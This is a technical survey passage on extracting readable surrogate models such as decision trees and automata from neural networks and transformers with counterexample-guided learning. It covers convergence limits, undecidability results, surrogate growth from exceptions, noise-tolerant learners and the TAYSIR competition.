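4. Each later counterexample removes at least one more rule, so the loop ends after at most 2,381 counterexamples.

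Littlestone's algorithm WINNOW needs far fewer counterexamples if only a few rules matter. It gives each of the 3,200 rules a starting weight of 1 and outputs "yes" if the rules that cover an input have a total weight above 1,600. After a wrong "no" it doubles the weights of those rules, and after a wrong "yes" it sets them to zero. If five rules describe the network, WINNOW needs at most 118 counterexamples. However, its surrogate is a weighted vote, which is harder to read than a list of rules.

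The number of counterexamples in a run also depends on which ones the search returns. Suppose the target is one of 1,048,576 thresholds on a single number. Littlestone shows that an unhelpful sequence of inputs can force 20 mistakes, although two examples, one on each side of the boundary, would identify any threshold. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the smallest number of well-chosen examples that is enough to identify any target in it. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, prove that a loop's worst case can never be lower than this number. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard.

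If the threshold can be any real number, the class is infinite, and counterexamples can keep appearing closer and closer to the boundary. Fidelity still improves quickly, as it does at the toy classifier's main boundaries.

All these limits assume that the learner takes earlier counterexamples into account. In the program-synthesis loop by Polgreen and colleagues, a solver checks each program exactly, but a neural network proposes the programs and may repeat a mistake. They state that their loop is not guaranteed to terminate. Greedy tree training can similarly fail to find a suitable tree even when one exists.

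### A surrogate that can grow but never match

Suppose the source network takes two numbers between 0 and 1, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs "yes" when their sum exceeds 1. Its boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. A surrogate decision tree that tests one number at a time has to approximate this diagonal with a staircase.

1. Divide the square into *k* vertical strips of width 1/*k*. Each strip has one test on *x*₂ and therefore two leaves, so the tree has 2*k* leaves.
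2. Within a strip, the network's boundary drops by 1/*k*. The disagreement is smallest if the tree's boundary is halfway down this drop.
3. Tree and network then disagree on two right-angled triangles, whose shorter sides all have length 1/(2*k*). Together, their area is 1/(4*k*²).
4. Adding up all *k* strips gives a total disagreement of 1/(4*k*).

| Steps | Leaves | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
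| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.01% |

No finite tree reaches zero error. Each leaf covers a box with horizontal and vertical edges, so the diagonal boundary must pass through the inside of at least one box. That box contains inputs with both labels, but the leaf gives them all the same one. An exact search can therefore always find another counterexample, so the loop never ends.

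Even approaching 100% fidelity requires corrections along the whole diagonal. If a tree has 25 equal steps and every further counterexample falls in the same strip, the other 24 strips don't change. Disagreement then never falls below 0.96%, no matter how many leaves the tree gains.

A two-leaf tree that tests *x*₁ + *x*₂ would match this network exactly. Goerigk and colleagues used this kind of test in their trees. Limited numerical precision also makes an exact match possible in principle. If both inputs come in steps of 0.001, a tree that tests one input at a time can match the network everywhere with 2,001 leaves, but not with fewer.

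Automata have the same problem with nesting. To recognise balanced parentheses up to depth *d*, a DFA needs *d* + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to *d* and one for strings it must reject regardless of what follows. L\* therefore finishes with ten states when the limit is eight levels.

Without a limit on nesting depth, every DFA makes mistakes. A DFA with *n* states must reach the same state on two of the *n* + 1 strings that consist of 0 to *n* opening parentheses. If both strings are followed by enough closing parentheses to balance the longer one, the shorter one is unbalanced, but the DFA gives both results the same label. A DFA with ten states therefore makes an error on some string of at most 20 symbols. Correcting that error adds states, but the larger DFA still makes errors. In the earlier parentheses experiment, the surrogates likewise gained about one level of nesting with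 each counterexample.

Termination is possible again if the user doesn't care about deep nesting. Stan and colleagues prove that a learner allowed to return any of several acceptable automata extends its set of prefixes at most *n* − 1 times if one of those automata has *n* states. If the user accepts any label for strings nested more than eight levels deep, the ten-state automaton is acceptable, so the learner needs at most nine extensions.

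### A surrogate with a size limit

Users often limit a surrogate's size to keep it readable. If no surrogate within the limit matches the network, the loop cannot correct every counterexample, and it may bring back mistakes it has already corrected.

Suppose the surrogate for the toy classifier is limited to one boundary. Apart from the sliver, the network outputs "no" at the low end of the range, "yes" in the middle and "no" at the high end. The surrogate must get one of these three regions wrong. If each refit minimises the number of errors on all the data so far, it misclassifies the region with the fewest inputs. The next counterexamples come mainly from that region and increase its share of the data until the refit misclassifies a different region instead. This can continue forever.

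Even with the boundary in the best position, fidelity is 73.9% if the surrogate gives up the low region, 53.9% if it gives up the middle one and 72.1% if it gives up the high one. Later surrogates are not necessarily better than earlier ones, so it makes sense to keep the one that does best in validation instead of the last one, as in DAgger.

Counterexamples can show that the limit is too small. On the toy classifier, the inputs 1, 5 and 9 are enough to prove that no surrogate with one boundary matches the network. For the trees with seven tests, the halving algorithm would eliminate all 18 quadrillion candidates by the 54th counterexample, proving that matching the network requires a larger tree or a different kind of surrogate.

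### A search that can miss disagreements

If the search is approximate, the loop can stop while the surrogate is still wrong. In the secret-string example, a surrogate that accepts the wrong 20-bit string disagrees with the target on just two of 1,048,576 strings. Its fidelity on random strings is 99.9998%, so it will almost certainly pass a PAC equivalence test based on random sampling, even though it has learned nothing about which string the target accepts.

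Conversely, a surrogate can be correct without anyone being able to recognise it as correct. Jha and Seshia count a loop as converged once its hypothesis is correct and never changes again, even if the learner has not detected this. Further searches will find no counterexamples, but a weak search may also find none when the surrogate is wrong.

### Which counterexamples and how much memory does a learner need?

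Jha and Seshia study whether better counterexamples can make a loop converge when the class is infinite. In their model, the target is a set of whole numbers. The learner receives a stream in which every member of this set eventually appears. It can also propose a set and receive a counterexample, which is a number in the proposed set but not in the target. They compare several kinds of counterexample:

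- **The smallest counterexample.** This doesn't allow the learner to identify any additional classes. If the learner receives 40, it can test each smaller number in its hypothesis by proposing a set that contains only that number. This reveals the smallest counterexample after at most 40 further queries.
- **Counterexamples below a fixed limit.** These are strictly weaker. Suppose the target contains either all whole numbers or all those up to some unknown maximum. Proposing "all numbers" normally produces a counterexample if there is a maximum. But if the search never goes beyond 1,000 and the maximum is 5,000, no counterexample appears. The learner sees only members of the target, and no finite number of members can show whether a maximum exists.
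- **Counterexamples below the largest member seen so far.** These fail in the same example, because every number outside the target is larger than all its members. For a learner with unlimited memory, they are strictly weaker than arbitrary counterexamples. With finite memory, however, each kind can identify some classes that the other can't. The limit on the counterexamples indicates how large the earlier members were, so the learner knows how far to search to recover those it has forgotten.

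In a search over strings, length plays a role similar to that of size in a search over numbers. Returning the shortest counterexample keeps later queries short but doesn't change which networks the loop can eventually describe. A fixed limit on the length of test strings does change this, because a network may behave differently on longer strings. Limited memory is rarely the problem in practice, since L\* and DAgger keep all their data. Jha and Seshia do not analyse how the kind of counterexample affects speed in infinite classes.

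### No general equivalence test for recurrent networks

Comparing two DFAs takes polynomial time, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that comparing a DFA with a recurrent network is undecidable when the network has ReLU units and unlimited numerical precision, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every such pair.

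Their networks and automata give each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in general:

1. A recurrent network can simulate any computer program. It stores the program's data in the digits of its hidden numbers and runs the simulation as it reads symbols. One unit stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1.
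2. The only input symbol is *a*. While the halting unit is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another *a* and 1/2 to the end of the string. A string of *n* symbols therefore has weight 1/2^(*n*+1).
3. An automaton with a single state gives every string exactly this weight.
4. If the program halts, the network's probabilities change and the two no longer agree. They are equivalent only if the program runs forever, so a general equivalence test would solve the halting problem.

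Therefore, no algorithm can compute an exact distance between such networks and automata, because a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent. An algorithm can compare them only on strings up to a given length, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this is EXP-hard, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

One version of the problem is decidable. Suppose the network's weights form a valid probability distribution, and the question is whether any string's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the network and the automaton. The algorithm checks strings one by one until the checked strings account for at least 95% of the total probability in both models. The remaining strings together have at most 5% in either model, so none of them can differ by more than 5 points. This guarantee is weak for long strings because their probabilities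 are usually tiny.

With a length limit, this version is NP-hard even for low-precision networks. However, the proof uses a trivial network with two hidden units, and the difficulty comes entirely from a probabilistic automaton, which can move to several states on the same symbol. The proof therefore has little bearing on deterministic surrogates.

The undecidability result doesn't apply directly to networks on real computers, which have limited precision and therefore finitely many internal states. L\* with an exact teacher would eventually finish on such a network, but the number of states can be far too large for this to help in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera also leave open whether an algorithm can decide if a network trained on a regular language has learned a regular one, so there is no known general way to check in advance whether the loop can end.

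### How to measure whether a loop is only patching

To measure whether corrections carry over to other inputs, one can draw new inputs from a fixed distribution after an update, run the network and both the old and new surrogates on them, and count the errors the update fixed and the errors it introduced. These inputs must play no part in the fitting or the search.

The table shows the expected counts on 1,000 random inputs for three updates to the toy classifier's surrogate.

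| Update | Corrected | Broken | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit after the counterexample 3 | 90 | 10 | 12.1% to 4.1% |
| Exception for the number 3 only | 0 | 0 | stays at 12.1% |
| Refit after the counterexample 9.405 | 1 | 79 | 0.1% to 7.9% |

All three updates correct the counterexample, so they look equally successful if only that input is checked. The first also corrects many similar inputs, the second adds an exception that corrects only the counterexample, and the third introduces more errors than it corrects. If every update to a surrogate with 40 yes/no features corrected only one input, a million rounds would correct about 0.0001% of the possible inputs.

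When disagreement is already low, one round may change it too little to measure. Adding one step to the staircase with 500 leaves lowers disagreement by only about four inputs in a million. Comparing surrogates that are many rounds apart is better. Going from 50 to 100 leaves lowers disagreement from 1% to 0.5%, or about 50 fewer errors on 10,000 fresh inputs.

The way disagreement changes over many rounds can also show that the kind of surrogate is unsuitable. On the staircase, disagreement multiplied by the number of leaves is always 0.5, so halving the disagreement requires twice as many leaves. If a real surrogate shows this pattern, a new kind of test at the tree's nodes may help more than further counterexamples.

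The choice of fresh inputs can make progress look like a patch. In the run on the even–even language, this would have happened with the counterexample *bb* if the test had used only strings of odd length. A second sample of random variations on the counterexample can show whether the update corrected similar inputs, even if they are rare in the main sample.

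## Why do surrogates grow, and do they stay readable?

Surrogates often grow because the source network has nearly learned a simple rule and departs from it on scattered inputs. L\* can't store such exceptions separately, so it builds each one into the automaton as extra states. The surrogate can then become hundreds of times larger while its fidelity hardly changes. (A surrogate also grows when its form does not suit the network, like the tree that approximates a diagonal boundary in steps.)

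### What a single exception costs

Suppose a network recognises the even–even language perfectly, except that it gives one string *w* of 20 symbols the wrong label. Four states describe the language, but an exact surrogate of this network needs 25:

1. After reading any prefix of *w*, the automaton has to remember that the exception is still possible and which symbols would complete it.
2. Counting the empty string and *w* itself, there are 21 such prefixes. A different ending completes each one, so no two can share a state.
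3. All other strings still need the original four states.

A hundred exceptions of this length can add about 2,000 states, or somewhat fewer if some share a beginning or ending. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 symbols over {a, b}, so the four-state surrogate already agrees with the network on 99.99% of them. Correcting the remaining 0.01% makes the surrogate up to 500 times larger.

Exceptions also make decision trees larger. If the path to a leaf leaves 33 yes/no features untested and the network classifies a single input there differently from the rest, the tree needs 33 more tests to isolate that input. A rule list needs only one more rule, placed before the others. That rule is long, but the general rules don't change.

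### Size and error in the TAYSIR competition

In *TAYSIR Competition*, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe a contest in extracting simple surrogates from networks trained on sequences. They trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 21, of which 11 accept or reject strings and 10 predict the next symbol. The organisers measured how often each submitted surrogate disagreed with its network on hidden test strings.

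*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which used the hypothesis to guide its tests for counterexamples. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that used L\* with PAC sampling on the same networks. The table compares the two teams on seven of the accept-or-reject networks.

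| Network | Training data | States, winner | Error, winner | States, Mayr and colleagues | Error, Mayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language | 7,708 | 7.5% | 38,400 | 8.4% |
| 2 | Regular language | 8 | 0% | 9 | 0% |
| 6 | Regular language | 18 | 0.002% | 2 | 0.001% |
| 8 | Proteins | no useful model | 32.7% | 1 | 32.7% |
| 9 | Context-free language | about 200 | 0.7% | 33,700 | 3.1% |
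| 10 | Context-free language | about 1,500 | 1.5% | 18,300 | 5.2% |
| 11 | Proteins | about 500 | 0.8% | 16,000 | 2.2% |

The error rates come from the organisers' results. Muškardin and colleagues give some of them as much smaller percentages, apparently because they put a percent sign after a fraction. For example, they give 0.075% for network 1, but the organisers' table has 0.07503, which is 7.5%. For network 6 they give 0.0002%, while the organisers' figure is 0.002%.

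On network 1, the winning team also tried a surrogate with 200 states. The report prints its error as "0.12%", which presumably means 12%. Going from 200 to 7,708 states therefore removed about 4.5 percentage points of error, or one point for roughly every 1,670 states added. If the network accepted about half of the test strings, a surrogate with one state would have an error of about 50%, so the first 200 states removed about 38 points, or one point for about every five states. On a test of 100,000 strings, 4.5 points are 4,500 strings, so the larger surrogate used about 7,500 more states to classify about 4,500 more strings correctly.

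The organisers had given participants 10,000 labelled strings for this network, and Muškardin and colleagues used them as extra tests in their equivalence queries. The 7,708-state surrogate labelled all 10,000 correctly but was wrong on 7.5% of the hidden strings. Many of its corrections evidently did not generalise to new inputs.

A much more accurate automaton probably existed. Network 1 had learned its regular language well enough to classify 99.8% of the organisers' test strings correctly. If the organisers scored the surrogates on similar strings, the DFA for that language would disagree with the network on only about 0.2% of them. Neither team found this DFA, and Muškardin and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a context-free language instead.

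Network 6 had the opposite problem. A two-state surrogate disagreed with the network on only one string in 100,000, and an 18-state surrogate did no better, but the 18-state surrogate grew much larger under stronger testing. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on a regular language and fails to generalise to all strings. The organisers' data support this, since the network misclassified about 0.3% of its test strings. If the competition used the same strings, the two-state surrogate reproduces almost all of these errors, so the network must have learned a slightly different rule from the intended one.

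Neither team found any structure in network 8, which predicts from a protein's sequence whether it is an enzyme. Muškardin and colleagues report that learning would have continued practically forever, and that stopping earlier or later made no difference to accuracy. Mayr and colleagues found that longer runs produced larger surrogates with more errors. They submitted a one-state automaton that rejects every string. The winning submission correctly classified just one more test string than theirs, out of roughly 4,800.

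Poor task performance does not explain this failure. Network 11 was trained on the same protein data and was right only 60% of the time, compared with 73% for network 8. Yet a surrogate with about 500 states described network 11 with an error of 0.8%.

### Exceptions as noise

A network that follows a simple rule with exceptions looks to a learner like a small DFA whose teacher sometimes gives wrong answers. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) tests what happens in this situation. The experiments start with a known DFA, add errors to its answers, and run the Kearns–Vazirani version of the learner with a PAC equivalence test. They then compare the learned automaton with the original DFA. The kinds of noise include:

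- **Output noise**, which flips the label of each string with a small probability.
- **Input noise**, which changes symbols in the string with a small probability before the DFA classifies it.
- **Counter noise**, which combines the DFA's answer with that of an automaton that can count without limit.

The learner handled random noise well but did poorly with counter noise, which follows a pattern that no DFA can describe. When output noise was below about 0.25%, the learned automaton was closer to the original DFA than the noisy answers were, so learning removed some of the errors. Above that level, learning added errors. The learned automata had about twice as many states as the originals.

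Random sampling can remove noise because it often misses the exceptions. The 369-sample PAC test from the first section has a 31% chance of including an exception if 0.1% of strings are exceptions, and a 98% chance if 1% are. Once the test returns an exception as a counterexample, L\* has to add states for it.

The surrogate's size therefore depends partly on how strong the search is. A strong search keeps finding exceptions where a weak one might have stopped at the simple rule, as happened with network 6. Even for network 2, where an eight-state surrogate made no errors on the hidden strings, stronger testing produced a surrogate with ten states.

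This may also help explain the failure on network 1. The network's error rate on test strings, about 0.2%, is close to the break-even point for output noise, and the network may err more often on the many strings L\* queries that are unlike those in the test set. Its errors may also follow a pattern. In the experiments, such errors were harder to remove than random noise.

### Learners built for persistent errors

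The usual protection against noise is to repeat each query and take the most common answer, as *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) explains. Maehren and colleagues did this with web servers. Repeating a query doesn't help with a neural network, because the network gives the same answer every time.

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, introduce a learner for such persistent errors, called CAPAL. L\* gives two prefixes separate states if a single suffix produces different labels. CAPAL compares them on many suffixes and separates them only if the labels differ more often than noise would explain:

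1. Suppose the teacher is wrong on a share η of strings. If two prefixes really belong to the same state, their labels for a suffix differ only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. This happens with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18% for η = 10%.
2. CAPAL adds a margin for chance, which shrinks as it tests more suffixes. With 100 suffixes and an accepted risk of 5%, the margin is about 14 percentage points.
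3. Two prefixes therefore share a state if their labels differ on at most 32% of the suffixes.

In the experiments, GPT-4o answered membership queries about languages described in plain English. Its error rate varied with how it was prompted. The table gives the share of target automata that each learner identified exactly.

| Wrong answers to membership queries | L\* | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
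| 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

All these shares are multiples of 1/28, so the comparison probably covers only 28 automata. An older noise-tolerant learner, LearnAnyway, did slightly better than CAPAL with one of the prompts. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses CAPAL to learn automata that make a Minecraft agent follow rules such as sleeping at night.

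CAPAL can't simply replace L\* in a loop that describes a network. It relies on an exact equivalence oracle whose counterexamples always have the correct label, and uses them to overrule wrong membership answers. When the network is the only source of labels, the oracle also returns the network's exceptions to the rule as counterexamples, and CAPAL would treat their labels as correct. Separating the rule from the exceptions would require an independent description of the rule, and someone who has that may not need a surrogate to learn it.

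CAPAL's statistical test is also designed to ignore rare differences. In the example with one exception, a prefix of *w* behaves like an ordinary string for every suffix except one, so CAPAL would normally merge the two. Merging them makes the surrogate smaller but could hide an error, such as an email network accepting "25.net".

Wallner and Aichernig instead prune the data in *It's Not a Feature, It's a Bug*. Their method ignores as few observations as possible so that the rest fit a deterministic automaton, and it recovered the correct models in three industrial cases. A network that always gives the same output for the same string produces no conflicting observations, so a large enough DFA can fit any finite set of its answers. The method would therefore ignore nothing unless the user limited the number of states. With a limit, it would ignore the observations that the best-fitting DFA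 of that size gets wrong.

### Limiting the surrogate's size

Stopping refinement early is a simpler way to keep a surrogate small. Muškardin and colleagues recommend the Kearns–Vazirani learner for networks whose behaviour no DFA can match, because it adds about one state per equivalence query, so the user can stop at almost any size. L\* usually needs fewer equivalence queries but can add many states between them.

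On networks 9 to 11, Muškardin and colleagues limited the Kearns–Vazirani learner to 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds. Mayr and colleagues ran L\* on the same networks for 18 to 21 hours and got surrogates that were 12 to 170 times larger and had more errors. On network 11, L\* reached 16,000 states without making an equivalence query, so no counterexample caused this growth. The states came from new rows that kept appearing during attempts to close the observation table.

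The two teams also used different tests, so the choice of learner may not explain the whole gap in error. Still, the surrogates with a limit were smaller and more accurate on all three networks.

In the experiments with noisy DFAs, returning an earlier hypothesis instead of the last one reduced the number of states by about a third when noise was low. However, stopping early does not necessarily keep the most important behaviour, because the surrogate's coverage depends on which counterexamples the search happened to find first. A test on new strings can show whether later hypotheses were worth their extra states.

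Limiting the length of test strings also keeps surrogates small. For networks 2 to 7, Mayr and colleagues sampled only strings of 22 symbols. Their surrogates had at most ten states and made almost no errors on the hidden strings. But a surrogate built this way omits any exceptions among longer strings, because the sampling doesn't cover them.

If a network outputs probabilities, the user can group them into intervals and treat all values in an interval as the same output. Muškardin and colleagues used 10 to 200 intervals, and their surrogates had between 55 and 1,412 states. They note that more intervals make the surrogates more accurate but require more computation to learn them.

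### Leaving some strings open

A surrogate can also stay small if the user doesn't require a correct output for every string. Laumen and colleagues give the example of an online shop that crashes when a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. A DFA that accepts exactly the sequences leading to a crash has 20 states, because it must also track logins, logouts and other details. When the teacher answers "don't care" for sequences that don't matter to the bug, their algorithm finds a much smaller automaton that describes only the two additions and the removal.

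Finding the smallest such automaton is NP-hard, and a solver took over 95% of the running time on most of the test problems. With a limit of 200 seconds, the algorithm solved all 95 problems based on four-state automata but only 54 of the 95 based on 23-state automata. The user also has to decide in advance which strings don't matter. If the network's exceptions are among the strings that matter, the surrogate still needs states for them.

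A separate list of exceptions avoids that decision. In the example with 100 exceptions, a four-state automaton and a list of 100 strings contain the same information as an automaton with about 2,000 states. A reader can understand the rule from the four states and look up the exceptions. But if the exceptions follow a pattern, such as all strings with a certain ending, a few extra states describe them better, because the list would have to be infinite.

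### Is a large surrogate still readable?

TAYSIR's scoring did little to reward readable surrogates. Half of the score depended on error, a quarter on memory and a quarter on computing time. An empty model used about 120 MB because of the software around it, while a DFA with 1,000 states and ten symbols takes up 37 kB, so the 7,708-state surrogate used 122 MB and the 18-state one used 120 MB. Extra states also add little computing time, because a DFA follows one transition per symbol however many states it has. No one tested how well people understood the surrogates.

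How much an automaton's size matters to a reader depends on the task. Tracing a string of 20 symbols takes 20 steps in either of these automata, so a reader can use even the large one to explain a single decision. Working out which strings the large one accepts in general is much harder, because the reader would have to find a pattern in 30,832 transitions, one for each of the four symbols in each of 7,708 states.

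Researchers disagree about whether such growth is a fault of the method. Dave and colleagues, who prefer clustering, think it is. On this view, a surrogate should recover the rule that the network has roughly learned, and an algorithm that hides this rule among thousands of exceptions has failed, even if each exception is real.

The opposing view is that a surrogate should describe the network, including its mistakes, so a large surrogate can be accurate when the network is complicated. A simpler model would have left out the security flaws that de Ruiter and Poll found in TLS servers. A network's exceptions can also matter if someone is likely to search for inputs that exploit them.

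But a surrogate can be inaccurate even when the differences between its states are real. On network 1, the larger surrogate gave neither a readable rule nor a faithful account of the exceptions. On network 6, the larger surrogate was useful only for studying the rare strings that the small one gets wrong.

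## What changes when the source network is a transformer?

Methods that need only a network's outputs, such as L\* with random sampling or guided tests, work on a transformer without changes. Searches that read hidden states are harder to apply, because a transformer has no single state vector that it updates with each symbol. Researchers have either found a substitute for that vector or done without one.

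### Why a transformer has no state to follow

Searching a recurrent network's hidden states works because the state vector holds all the information the network retains about a string. If the network gives different outputs when the same continuation follows two strings, the strings' state vectors must differ, so some boundary can put them in separate regions.

A transformer keeps the whole string available. It gives each position a vector, and its *attention* layers update that vector with a weighted average of vectors from other positions. A classifier then takes one final vector as input. When a symbol is appended, the transformer uses the earlier positions again rather than continuing from the old final vector, so it can use details that the old vector left out.

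A network that recognises balanced brackets rejects both "(" and "((", but when ")" is added to each, it accepts "()" and rejects "(()". A recurrent network needs different state vectors for "(" and "((" to do this. A transformer could give both the same final vector, since its classifier only has to reject them, and still classify the longer strings correctly. If the two vectors are the same, no boundary can separate them.

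Part of a transformer's calculation can still run symbol by symbol. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the attention of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network. It stores the total weight so far and the weighted average so far. If the total is 4 and the average is 0.75, a new position with weight 4 and value 0.25 changes them to 8 and 0.5. (As printed, their last step divides by the total once more, although the update has already done this.)

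However, the weights depend on the last symbol of the string, so appending a symbol changes them all and the calculation has to start again. In their one-layer model, one could avoid this by keeping a separate running average for every possible last symbol. In a deeper transformer, the weights in later layers can depend on the whole string, so a fixed number of running averages is not enough.

### Two substitutes for the state vector

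Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. Their transformers were versions of BERT, which reads a whole string and summarises it in one vector. The recurrent network learned to reproduce both the transformer's outputs and this summary vector. Zhang and colleagues then applied to the recurrent network the usual refinement loop for such networks, which uses L\* and a partition of the state vectors.

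In tests on 16 regular languages, the transformers learned 11 well. For those 11, the extracted DFAs agreed with the transformers on 95% to 100% of strings. For four of the other five, agreement was between 69% and 76%.

The loop's counterexamples are strings on which the DFA and the imitation disagree, so further rounds can't correct an error in the imitation itself. The result was strange for the fifth badly learned language, parity, where the network must tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The imitation agreed with the transformer on 49.9% of strings, but the DFA extracted from the imitation agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. Because there are only two labels, the DFA and the imitation can have agreed on at most 50.3%, so the DFA described the transformer well but not the imitation it was extracted from. This could happen if the transformer gave nearly every string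 the same label and the loop stopped at a trivial DFA.

When a transformer had learned a language badly, the extracted automaton had around 30 states, while the automaton for the intended language had fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. But L\* also produced oversized automata from recurrent networks that had learned their languages imperfectly, so the size alone is weak evidence about transformers in particular.

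In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) consider it unnecessary to train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer. They point out that the resulting states would belong to the recurrent network, not to the transformer. They instead partition the transformer's final vectors, which are the input to its output layer. To find the vector for a longer string, they run the transformer on the whole string again. The rest of the loop works as it does for recurrent networks.

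Their main experiment avoids the problem of "(" and "((". They trained one-layer transformers to output the *state* that the target automaton reaches after each string, so the final vector had to contain that state. In a network that only accepts or rejects strings, the final vector need not contain the state. The surrogate is a Moore machine, an automaton in which each state has one of several labels.

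Across seven languages and three networks for each, the loop recovered the intended machine in 19 of 21 runs, usually in under a third of a second. It did so in two of the three parity runs, but the transformers had learned parity only for strings shorter than those in training. At the end of 100-symbol strings, the surrogates agreed with the transformers 49.6% of the time, and the first disagreement came after about 18 symbols on average. The search had stopped after finding no difference on short strings, as it did with the made-up recurrent network that failed after 22 *a*'s.

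In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings of a language whose strings consist entirely of ones. On the last ten positions of the test strings, the transformers had zero accuracy, but the extracted machines had perfect fidelity, agreeing with them every time. The transformers had never seen a 0 in training and treated strings containing a 0 as still valid. This error was visible in the extracted machines, which lacked a state for invalid strings.

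### Balanced brackets as trees

The tree-automaton method of da Silva and Yovine uses only the transformer's decision to accept or reject each string, so it needs no state vector. A PAC test replaces the original method's search through a recurrent network's internal state.

Suppose *a* stands for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one, so *aabb* means "(())". The method turns each balanced string into a tree. An opening bracket has a left branch, which holds whatever is inside the pair, and a right branch, which starts with the matching closing bracket. A closing bracket has a single branch, which holds whatever follows the pair. A dot marks an empty branch. Reading the tree from the top, left branches before right, gives the string back.

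A *tree automaton* works from the ends of the branches towards the top and assigns a state to each part of the tree. Two states are enough for balanced brackets of any depth, which no DFA can handle:

1. An empty branch has the state "balanced".
2. A closing bracket above a "balanced" branch has the state "closed".
3. An opening bracket has the state "balanced" if its left branch is "balanced" and its right branch is "closed".
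4. The automaton accepts the tree if the top is "balanced". It rejects trees with any other combination.

The learner builds its table from trees instead of strings, and many of the trees it must query don't follow the encoding. Da Silva and Yovine sort all trees into three classes.

| Class | Example | String | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a(a(·, b(·)), b(·)) | *aabb* | Nothing |
| B | a(a(b(·), ·), b(·)) | *aabb* | The string is balanced, but a closing bracket is on the wrong branch |
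| C | a(a(·, b(·)), ·) | *aab* | The string itself is unbalanced |

The original method runs the network only on class A and answers "no" for everything else. This loses nothing for class B, because a class A tree already covers the same string, but for class C the network's real answer may not be "no". Da Silva and Yovine's extended learner therefore also runs the network on class C. It still answers "no" for class B without running the network, since asking about the same string in several forms would only add duplicates to the table.

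The PAC test draws random trees, not random strings. A balanced string has exactly one correct tree, but an unbalanced string can come from several trees, none of which is the standard one. The guarantee therefore concerns the share of trees, not strings, that the surrogate gets wrong.

### How a restricted set of queries hides disagreements

Da Silva and Yovine ran both learners on a transformer that someone else had trained to recognise balanced brackets.

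| | Restricted learner | Extended learner |
|---|---|---|
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| States in the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
| Unbalanced queries checked | 78 | 12,001 |
| Of these, accepted by the transformer | 33 | 9,535 |

The restricted learner returned a perfect description of balanced brackets, but the transformer accepted thousands of the unbalanced inputs that the extended learner tried, including 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. The 33 acceptances in the first column come from a separate monitor that logged the transformer's real answers without passing them to the restricted learner.

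The 9,535 acceptances are a count of trees, so the number of different strings may be smaller. The learner also chose which trees to ask about, so the acceptance rate of 79% (9,535 out of 12,001) may not hold for all unbalanced strings. But a single accepted unbalanced string is enough to show that the transformer's language is not the language of balanced brackets.

More time would not have helped the restricted learner. It can run the network only on balanced strings, so it would get the same answers from a perfect network and one that accepts everything. When Da Silva and Yovine tested an artificial target that accepts every string, the restricted learner again returned two states, while the extended one returned 21. The PAC test can't catch this error either, because on unbalanced strings it compares the surrogate with the automatic "no" instead of with the network. Its guarantee is correct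 but doesn't cover the network's behaviour on those strings.

On 15 artificial targets that did reject all ill-formed strings, the two learners produced identical results, so the extra queries don't create disagreements where there are none. The evidence about transformers is thin, though. A second transformer rejected every non-empty string tested, so only one network showed a difference between the learners.

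The errors can also disappear after extraction. Da Silva and Yovine convert each tree automaton into a grammar, using only the parts that matter for balanced strings. In their samples, the grammars from both learners accepted exactly the same balanced strings. Someone who reads only the extended learner's grammar would again see a description of balanced brackets, while the evidence against that description remains in the 53-state automaton and the log of accepted strings.

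A scoring method can have the same blind spot. Some studies of transformers train the network to predict which symbols may come next, and count a string as accepted if each of its symbols is among those predicted for that position. Adriaensen and Maene point out that nothing after the first invalid symbol affects this score. A network can therefore get a perfect score without learning that an error makes the whole string invalid.

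### Language models that output probabilities

A language model gives every possible next symbol a probability after each prefix, including a special end-of-string symbol, instead of accepting or rejecting strings. The simplest way to use it with L\* is to choose a probability threshold for each symbol, like the 1% in the earlier experiment on three kinds of bracket. The surrogate is then an ordinary DFA, but it treats a symbol with a probability of 2% like one with 90%.

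A *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton*, or PDFA, moves between states like a DFA, but each state also has a probability for every next symbol. A network can produce slightly different probabilities after almost every prefix, so a surrogate could need a separate state for each prefix to match them exactly.

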